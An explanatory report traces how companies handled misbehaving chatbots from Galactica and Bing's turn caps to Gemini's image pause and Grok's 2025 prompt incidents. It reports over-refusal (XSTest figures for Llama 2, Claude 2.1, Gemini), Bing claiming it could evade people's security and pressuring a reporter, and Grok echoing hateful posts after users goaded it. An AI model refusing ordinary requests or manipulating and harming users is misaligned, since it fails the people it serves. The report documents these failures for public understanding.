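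Keeping the demo online produced useful research. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues describe more than 353,000 conversations that Meta collected and released. About 30% of participants were hostile or sent toxic messages, but the team found ways for the model to learn from most of the conversations without imitating the trolls. Reviewers rated 94.4% of the retrained model's responses as good, up from 85.3%. The retrained model also gave safer responses in difficult conversations.

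Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, on November 15, 2022. Meta promoted it as a tool to summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles, but it also invented facts and citations. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. He worried because the false answers were grammatical and looked like real science. A plausible false claim about chemistry is usually harder for readers to recognize than a racist joke, and others may cite it before a specialist notices the error.

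Meta took the Galactica demo down on November 17. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had withdrawn the demo so that people would not be misled, and that Galactica invented things less often than other models because of its scientific training. She conceded that Meta had misjudged what people would expect, and said that today she would "just manage the release".

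Ross Taylor, who led the research, gave the fullest account of what his team lost through the withdrawal. The team had wanted to collect the questions scientists ask, to train later models. It also had an agreement to build a writing assistant for Overleaf, a website where researchers write papers. Taylor called the criticism "obviously overblown" in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. But in an earlier statement, quoted in Willison (2023), he wrote that the eight overstretched people on his team had released a base model "without checks" and "should have known better".

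The loss seems real but limited. BlenderBot 3 showed that researchers can learn a lot from a public demo even when many users are trying to break it, and Galactica's demo lasted only three days. But the model remained available to download, as The Conversation pointed out, so scientists could continue to study it, and anyone determined to generate fake papers could continue to do so.

Meta might have been able to fix part of the problem without withdrawing the demo. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, accepting less accurate citations in exchange for better prose. Lowering it might have reduced the invented references, though probably not the other errors. Taylor also said that he might not be free to discuss the true reasons for the withdrawal and that they would shock people. That makes it hard to know how much weight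 to give Pineau's explanation or why Meta treated its two models so differently.

### Why companies withdrew chatbots

Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because they were free experiments that had been public for less than a day and about three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. Latitude's game was its business and had paying subscribers, and Latitude kept it running while repairing the filter. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online even though it was also a free experiment, so companies could keep a model up through bad press. But a large company had little to gain from that and a reputation to protect. Taylor thought that better training might not have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the controversies around the 2016 election.

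The tools for making smaller corrections were also poor. Galactica's demo had a list of blocked words, and Taylor recalled that it caused a backlash by excluding words that were harmless in context. AI Dungeon had an optional word filter called "safe mode", but some players noticed that it improved the game's erotic writing by forcing the model to use euphemisms. In 2015, after Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, Google blocked the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp" entirely. A company that could only block words was unlikely to fix a problem precisely, so taking the product down was simpler.

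### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT made things up and was presented as research. But OpenAI had trained it on people's rankings of its answers, partly so that it would decline inappropriate requests, and had added a separate filter. OpenAI also planned from the start to correct the model while people used it. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2022) said that it expected the filter to produce false positives and false negatives, asked users to report them, and promised regular updates. It also warned that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

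Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). It reached a million users in five days. By late January, Microsoft was reportedly investing another $10 billion in OpenAI and had begun selling OpenAI's technology to business customers (Carpenter, 2023). Taking ChatGPT offline would now disrupt millions of people and a major business partner.

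ChatGPT's success also made caution look like a competitive disadvantage. LeCun said that BlenderBot 3 had been boring "because it was made safe", citing its habit of changing the subject when users asked about religion. Tiku (2023) reported in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* that ChatGPT, by contrast, would discuss falsehoods in the Quran or write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. LeCun had an interest in explaining away a rival's success, and safety was not the only difference between the two chatbots. Still, others at the large companies drew a similar conclusion. Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, and Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

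## Bing's limits, excess refusals and the Gemini image pause, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a new version of Bing that combined its search engine with a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model. The test was open to a limited group of people in more than 169 countries. Some testers began publishing long conversations in which the chatbot, known inside Microsoft as Sydney, turned hostile or strange. Microsoft kept it online, unlike Tay, the chatbot it had withdrawn seven years earlier.

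*Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these conversations, includes one in which the chatbot claimed it could get around people's security and privacy without their noticing. In another, a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, and it declared its love for him and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other. When the Associated Press asked for comment, Microsoft declined, but the chatbot complained that it was "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot", according to a report Willison quotes.

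### Bing's turn limits

After the first week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. Problems arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both faults follow from how chatbots work. Before each reply, the software gives the model the text of the conversation so far, and the model writes a likely continuation. At the start, that text is mostly Microsoft's standing instructions and a question or two. After an hour of questions about the chatbot's secret feelings, most of the text is on that subject, and much of it is the chatbot's own answers, so one strange reply makes another more likely.

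On February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which erased the earlier text. Microsoft justified the limits with its own data, in which the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

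The cap addressed the cause, since a conversation can't drift very far in five turns. But it was crude because it also cut off people doing ordinary tasks, such as comparing hotels. Testers asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft began to relax the cap four days after imposing it.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
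| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase and said the company had imposed the cap because of only "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not usually find. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found the extra turn unimpressive. On February 24 Microsoft raised the daily limit and stopped counting ordinary searches toward it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The company did not publicize the March 4 increase, which Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) confirmed from an executive's Twitter account.

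When the limit reached ten turns, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi attributed the quality of the conversations to engineers' "steady progress" (Digital Trends, 2023). The limit rose to 15 turns five days later (OnMSFT, 2023). Microsoft first tried 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go", and gHacks reported in *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* that it could return to 15 if problems appeared. Microsoft raised the limit to 30 in June, about a month after opening the chatbot to everyone (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

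A turn limit is easy to relax gradually because it is a number. Microsoft could raise it slightly, watch what happened, and lower it again the same day if necessary, though none of the announced changes lowered it. By late March the limit was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so the cap can no longer have been preventing that trouble. Either the model had improved, as Mehdi suggested, or Microsoft had become more tolerant of an occasional odd conversation. In both cases the cap had given the company several weeks to adjust.

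Microsoft also let users choose the chatbot's tone. It described a "Precise" setting with short answers suited to searching, a "Creative" one with longer answers, and a "Balanced" one between them. Some testers had enjoyed the chatbot as entertainment, which Microsoft admitted it had not fully foreseen. Offering a choice meant Microsoft didn't have to pick one personality for both those users and people looking up information such as a train timetable.

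### ChatGPT and Donald Trump

OpenAI faced a different complaint in the same weeks. In early February someone posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but had written one about Joe Biden. The post got 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. ChatGPT's stated reason was that it did not produce "partisan, biased or political" content, yet its poem called Biden "a leader with a heart so true", as *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reported. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, called this "a serious concern".

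Semafor distinguished two accusations that critics tended to conflate: that OpenAI's staff had deliberately blocked certain political requests, and that they had programmed ChatGPT's answers to lean left. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule or trained the model specifically to avoid Trump, and that they could not explain the refusal. They had already noticed a whole category of requests that ChatGPT refused but should have answered.

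Semafor suggested a plausible explanation. The people who graded ChatGPT's answers during training would have marked down inflammatory ones, and much online writing about Trump is inflammatory, so the model may have learned to treat his name as a sign of inflammatory content. If so, the bias was real but unintended, and OpenAI could not fix it by deleting a line of code.

On February 16, the day before Microsoft capped Bing, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The company conceded that many complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid. It said that human reviewers rate the model's answers under written guidelines that forbid favoring any political group, and that any biases that still emerge "are bugs, not features". OpenAI promised reviewers clearer instructions about controversial figures and themes. It also admitted that ChatGPT refused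 some requests it should answer and answered some it should refuse, and said it expected to reduce both errors.

OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) found that they dated from July 2022 and were updated in December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI told reviewers that ChatGPT could argue for one side of "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights when a user asked, and gave an argument for using more fossil fuels as an example. For genocide or terrorist attacks, ChatGPT should instead describe the arguments made by historical people and movements. None of these examples called for refusing a flattering poem about a former president, which supports OpenAI's claim that the refusal was a mistake.

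OpenAI's longer-term answer was to let users customize ChatGPT within limits. The company wanted to allow answers that many people, including its own staff, would strongly disagree with. But it warned that too much customization could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Two years later, complaints about similar behavior forced it to roll back GPT-4o.

Others soon tested whether the slant went beyond a few viral examples. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes one test from April 2023, in which testers told ChatGPT to consider only facts and answer "Support" or "Not support" to a series of political statements. They put each statement in two opposite forms, always in a new conversation, and repeated each three times. ChatGPT consistently supported the claims that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and that a ban on semi-automatic weapons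 would benefit it, and rejected the opposite claims. On other subjects it contradicted itself. For example, it rejected both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy.

The test is decent evidence that ChatGPT leaned left when forced to take a side, and Brookings cited a preprint by German researchers that reached a similar conclusion. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary users saw. When ChatGPT was asked directly whether Trump or Biden was a good president, both answers began with a statement of neutrality, but only the one about Biden listed accomplishments. Brookings also found that small changes in wording could change an answer, and that some answers changed when the testers repeated a question.

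ChatGPT still refused to write the Trump poem in mid-April, about ten weeks after the viral post, but wrote one in early May. Because its answers vary, one poem doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem. The delay is consistent with a behavior that came from training.

### How to kill a computer program

Like OpenAI's model, Meta's Llama 2 refused too much. Meta released the language model in July 2023 for anyone to download. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request", apparently because it misread "coke" as cocaine.

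That example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first widely used test for such mistakes. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, each worded like a dangerous question. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, as in killing time or blowing up a balloon. Others ask about video games, historical events, or the private details of fictional characters. The team also wrote 200 dangerous questions, mostly by changing a few words of the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

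Three of the researchers labeled the responses, with two labeling each one. A full refusal did not answer the question. A partial refusal mixed refusing with answering, as when Llama 2 declined to encourage killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to do it. The two labels matched at least 93.8% of the time for every model.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Dangerous questions fully refused |
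|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 95 of the 250 safe questions, including 24 of the 25 about violence in games and other safe settings, its worst category. Without the prompt, it fully refused only 35 and still did not fully comply with any of the dangerous questions, so the prompt provided almost no extra protection on this test.

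A safety prompt did help Mistral 7B, a smaller model from the French company Mistral. The model went from fully refusing under a quarter of the dangerous questions to refusing most of them, though its full refusals of safe questions also rose from 2 to 24. Röttger and colleagues shared their results with Mistral, which soon added a note that the original model was intentionally unmoderated and offered the safety prompt as an alternative. Meta removed Llama 2's prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism. The same test helped push Meta to loosen its model and Mistral to tighten its own.

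GPT-4's results show that reducing one kind of error need not increase the other by the same amount. It refused dangerous questions as reliably as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, but it refused fewer than half as many safe ones. Most of its mistakes involved private information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

Röttger and colleagues blame the mistakes on "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model responds to particular words rather than the meaning of the sentence. If "killing" appeared mainly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse whenever the word appeared. This is a learned version of the AI Dungeon blocklist that confused a laptop's age with a child's. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data, but it fits the inconsistency of the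 refusals. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 would explain how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but not how to beat one's partner at checkers.

The 38% figure comes from single-sentence English questions that the researchers wrote to catch this fault, so it does not measure how often Llama 2 refused ordinary requests. *Llama we doing this again* quotes Meta's figure of roughly 0.05% for false refusals on its own data of ordinary helpful requests. Both figures could be right, since refusals might have been rare for users who never mentioned weapons or killing, while a programmer asking how to kill a process might have met several in a day.

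Röttger and colleagues also accepted some needless refusals. They thought some excess caution was reasonable if it prevented unsafe answers, which can hurt people. A model that explains how to stage a massacre for a television show might give the same explanation to someone who mentions a show only to get an answer.

By early 2024 people were joking about chatbots' excessive refusals. A chatbot called Goody-2 refused every request, including "what's 2+2", on the grounds that any question might be dangerous. Lacher, one of its makers, counted more than half a million messages in its first two weeks. Connecticut Public's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2* (2024) compared it to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to open the pod bay doors.

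Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was among the models that users found too cautious. In one of Anthropic's own examples, it declined on ethical grounds to help outline a science fiction novel. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models "often made unnecessary refusals", according to AIwire (2024). The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that wrong refusals on XSTest fell from 35.1% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models. The smaller Claude 3 models improved less.

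Anthropic had used customer and user feedback to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 refused, and turned them into tests for the new models. It also tested the models on real chatbot conversations, which contain both toxic and ordinary messages, to check that they still refused harmful requests. It measured refusal rates automatically, by having another model grade the answers or having software search them for typical refusal phrases. Röttger and colleagues had found that such methods can miscount. For example, one response to a question about a dead hamster looked like a refusal because it began by saying sorry. Anthropic's 9% is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4's 6.4%, but the drop between two Claude models is too large for miscounting to explain.

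Meta followed in April with Llama 3. Meta (2024) said that developers had complained about Llama 2 refusing innocuous questions, and that it had trained the new model on examples that distinguish, for instance, killing a computer program from killing a neighbor. It called Llama 3 "significantly less likely" to refuse wrongly but gave no figure. Ollama's *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), a post by a distributor of AI software, put Llama 3's false refusals at less than a third of Llama 2's. Pressure may also have come from inside Meta, since Tom's Guide's *Move over Gemini and ChatGPT* relayed a report that Meta's leaders considered Llama 2 "too safe".

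Developers' complaints gave both companies specific refusals to train against, but the corrections were slow, taking nine months in Meta's case, because both companies put the main fix into a new model. These figures describe models replaced long ago, and a low refusal rate in one model does not carry over to every later product. SC Media (2026) reported that in April 2026 developers were again complaining that Anthropic blocked harmless requests, this time because of a safety classifier on Claude Opus 4.7.

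### Gemini's images of people

While Anthropic and Meta were training their models to refuse less, Google had a scandal over how its chatbot, Gemini, depicted people. Google added an image generator to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people at all (Gizmodo, 2024). On Thursday, February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people (Android Central, *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*).

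The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Search, gave Google's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and that the pause was temporary. He identified two faults, which Engadget describes in *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become "way more cautious" over time than Google intended, and refused some requests that were not offensive.

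The first fault explains the Viking images. If someone asks for a picture of a person walking a dog without describing the person, Gemini has to choose what the person looks like, and varying the choice is sensible. Google had applied the same default to requests that didn't mention race but whose era and place largely determined how people should look, such as a request for German soldiers in 1943.

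The second fault is the over-refusal that XSTest measured. 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* quotes the company's view that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. A model trained to be careful around race could treat the word "white" in such a request as a warning sign, much as Llama 2 treated "kill". Fixing the first fault would not have fixed this one, because a Gemini that drew historically accurate Vikings might still have refused to draw the veterinarian.

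Google was probably trying to avoid an older complaint about bias, although many people took the pictures as proof of a political agenda at the company. Critics had objected for years that image generators mostly drew white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive. TechRadar's *Google explains how Gemini’s AI image generation went wrong* notes that the company tuned Gemini to avoid some of the "traps" of earlier image technology. Those traps included violent and sexually explicit pictures, so the connection with complaints about bias is partly an inference. But Google had little other reason to tell an image generator to vary the people it drew, and it would have faced the older criticism if it had not.

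That makes Gemini a clear case of overshoot, and the opposite complaint came from a different and much louder group. Unlike in the change from Tay to Zo, the first complaint concerned the whole industry, which shows that a company can overshoot in response to another company's scandal.

Google's pause was also a blunter measure than Microsoft's cap on Bing, because a turn limit can be set at five, six or 30, while generating images of people was either on or off. The pause did not affect images of landscapes and animals. Google said it would test the feature extensively before restoring it, and warned that Gemini would still sometimes produce inaccurate images because all such models are known to invent details.

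### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, three months after the Gemini image pause, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above ordinary search results for users across the United States. Some of these summaries embarrassed Google again. One suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, advice that came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google was less willing to switch off AI Overviews than it had been to pause Gemini's image feature.

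Both pieces of advice came from sources that the model had summarized without recognizing the joke, so retraining it to be more cautious would not have addressed the cause. Google kept AI Overviews running and changed what went into them. It added ways to detect nonsensical questions that should not get a summary, used less satire, and relied less on posts by ordinary users where these could give misleading advice. It also showed summaries less often for some kinds of search where they had not been helpful.

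These filters were narrower than the Gemini pause, partly because Google understood the fault better. It could trace a bad summary to a particular page, whereas for the Viking images it had to work out how its tuning had affected a model's responses to thousands of different requests. The filters could also exclude good sources, since a Reddit post is sometimes the best available answer to a question about a broken dishwasher. This is hard to see from outside because people don't complain about sources they don't know were left out.

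### The first Model Spec

In February 2023 OpenAI published its guidelines on political topics two weeks into an argument about them. On May 8, 2024, it tried to publish its rules before an argument began, releasing the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), which covered far more than politics.

Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the draft had three kinds of principle. Objectives were broad aims, such as helping the user. Rules were firm limits for particular dangers. Defaults were behaviors to follow when nobody had given other instructions, such as not trying to change anyone's mind. The draft also gave guidance on what to do when objectives or instructions conflicted.

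Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the Model Spec because people could now check whether odd ChatGPT behavior was intended or a side effect of training. During the argument over the Trump poem, critics had only OpenAI's word that no rule forbade it, and Google's critics were in a similar position in 2024. If Google had published in advance that Gemini should vary the people in its pictures only when a request didn't specify them, the Viking pictures would have been just as wrong, but critics would have had a harder time claiming that Google wanted them.

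OpenAI intended the draft to guide the researchers and data labelers who produce training examples. It had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from instructions it already used, and it was still working on ways for models to learn directly from the text. Anthropic had instead used a constitution, a list of written principles, in training. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes how an AI system judged the model's answers against those principles.

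OpenAI gave the public two weeks, until May 22, to comment on the draft. By 2025 the document had grown to 187 pages, and OpenAI had revised it to let ChatGPT discuss more controversial subjects, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*.

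## Loosened political speech and the Grok incidents, 2025

In 2025 two American companies loosened the limits on what their chatbots would say about politics. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec and trained its models to follow it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok while people were using it, and had to explain three scandals in five months.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

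OpenAI published the revised Model Spec on February 12, nine months after the first draft. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate any subject with AI "without arbitrary restrictions".

The first draft had already told models to stay objective on contested topics and to argue for any point of view on request. OpenAI went further in the revision, writing under the heading "No topic is off limits" that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". The draft had also told models not to try to change anyone's mind by default. The revision only forbids models from pursuing an agenda of their own, so a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get the case for taxes.

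The model should describe laws, norms and differing views on moral questions such as euthanasia, without taking a side. OpenAI conceded that this could mean staying neutral "on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive". The model should still say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

OpenAI also gave each rule a level of authority, which determines which rule the model follows when two conflict. Neutrality is a default that users and developers can override, so a developer may build a chatbot that argues against affirmative action. But nobody outside OpenAI can override the bans on hateful content about protected groups and on political manipulation aimed at particular people or demographic groups. A model following the Spec would write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, but it would not list reasons to put Christians in camps.

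OpenAI said it had drawn on comments about the draft, its experience with users, and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behavior. It also wrote difficult test questions for each principle and published them with the Spec. Its models now followed the Spec significantly better than its best model of the previous May, and OpenAI credited most of the gain to better training. It admitted that the models in its products did not yet fully match the Spec.

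Critics noticed that the change came three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. A January order had already called for AI "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. Trump had also just backed Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project in which OpenAI was a partner. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* called the timing notable and argued that removing protections is itself a political stance. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, suspected that at least the timing and framing involved some "trying to impress the new administration", though he had not yet read the whole document. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* (2025) quoted his post alongside OpenAI's denial of any political motive.

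Some evidence supports the denial. In February 2023, when Joe Biden was president, OpenAI had already said it wanted ChatGPT to give answers that many people would strongly disagree with, and much of the new text came from the 2024 draft. The policy probably didn't originate with the new administration. But Trump's return could have affected when OpenAI announced the policy and how much the company advertised "intellectual freedom". Brundage suggested little more than that.

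OpenAI's models became less restrictive. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics, and GPT-5 refused less often than the older GPT-4.1 on almost all of them. One exception to this trend came in August 2025, when GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel. OpenAI announced no change that would explain it.

### Grok's first two prompt incidents

Grok answers questions in private chats and on X, the social network Musk owns, where anyone can tag it in a thread and get a public reply. Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking".

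In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users read the prompt.

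Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. In April, testers found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might also be steering Grok in other ways, such as fine-tuning. Nobody could check this by reading the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose those methods too.

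Someone at xAI changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, according to the company statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever they had asked. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers. When people complained, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

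xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. Musk had often promoted the same claims about South Africa, which made critics suspicious of this explanation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to review every change, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

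On May 15 Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder wrote that this might be a side effect of the same edit, which, by Grok's description, told it to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. A chatbot's description of its prompt is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, an instruction written for one subject had changed the answers on another. By May 21 Grok was again relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

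### The July posts

In June a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing political violence in the United States deadlier than left-wing violence. Several studies support Grok's claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

That weekend xAI added two lines to the published prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

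By July 8, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It posted stereotypes about Jewish surnames, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. That day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and stopped Grok's public replies. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that people could still chat with it privately.

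Late on July 11 xAI apologized and gave a different cause. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions from "deprecated code", meaning code that should no longer have been in use. The instructions were active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI's engineers blamed after experimenting with the prompt. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts instead of refusing. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

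This account fits the timing, but it leaves out the line that xAI had deliberately added days earlier. Both sets of instructions stopped operating on July 8, so the fact that the posts ended then doesn't show which set was responsible. NPR traced the behavior to the weekend's edit. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact expected the causes of Grok 3's problems to persist in its successor, Grok 4. Grok also made some of its Nazi references unprompted, which is hard to explain if it was only echoing users.

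The old lines probably made Grok much worse, since the most extreme posts came within hours of their return. But someone at xAI had written those lines for Grok, and the prompt the company had just published had similar instructions. xAI's account explains Grok's praise of Hitler better than its shift to the right.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, as planned, and soon had two more faults to fix. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of July 15. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral posts about MechaHitler, so publicity about the first failure helped cause another. When someone asked what it thought about an issue, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that it did this for US immigration policy but not for the best type of mango, and that nothing in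 the official prompt told it to. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and told Grok not to trust websites about its own identity.

By then xAI had also restored Grok's permission to make politically incorrect claims, about a week after removing it. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a July 13 post in which Musk complained that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. If he believed that a model trained on the internet would lean left by default, the scandal gave him no reason to stop pushing Grok to the right.

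### How one sentence changed so many answers

The New York Times tested how much the system prompt affected Grok's answers. Reporters gave Grok the prompts xAI had used on different dates and asked it the same 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder describes the results in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the evidence pointed to the left.

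On July 11, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. By then, xAI's prompt edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the test questions, especially those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts caused most of the shift, although the test could not recreate the hostile threads on X where Grok had posted its worst replies.

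A single sentence can have this much influence because the system prompt is part of the text that the model continues. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". People who announce online that they are being politically incorrect often go on to say something offensive, and much less often something well substantiated. The phrase may therefore have prompted Grok to imitate that style of writing, when xAI wanted to permit only certain claims. This is an inference, because outsiders can't inspect Grok's training data.

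The instruction to match the tone of a thread would have made this worse, because one hateful reply made another more likely. The same had happened with strange replies in Bing's long conversations.

### What publishing the prompts achieved

| Instruction to Grok | Could outsiders read it? | How they learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Yes | Users read the prompt |
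| May: claims about South Africa | Only by asking Grok | Grok's off-topic replies |
| July 6: allow politically incorrect claims | Yes | Outsiders read the prompt |
| July 7: return of the old lines | Apparently not | Grok's antisemitic posts |

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders find and explain problems. By the morning of July 8, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, had connected Grok's shift to the right with the new lines in its prompt. Grok had, for example, told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported Hansen's explanation in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, which does not mention Hitler. The public record of old prompts probably also made the New York Times test possible.

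But publishing the prompts didn't prevent the July incident, which came less than eight weeks after xAI promised to publish them. People can't tell how a sentence will affect a model just by reading it, and even xAI's engineers had to experiment to find the lines they blamed. The published text also left out other influences on Grok's answers, such as its training and the outdated code. Willison (2025) relayed an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its prompt.

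The other measures xAI promised in May were more likely to prevent an incident, but they don't seem to have worked well. A review of every change should have caught the old instructions. xAI noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8, yet Grok kept posting into the afternoon.

### The federal order on neutrality

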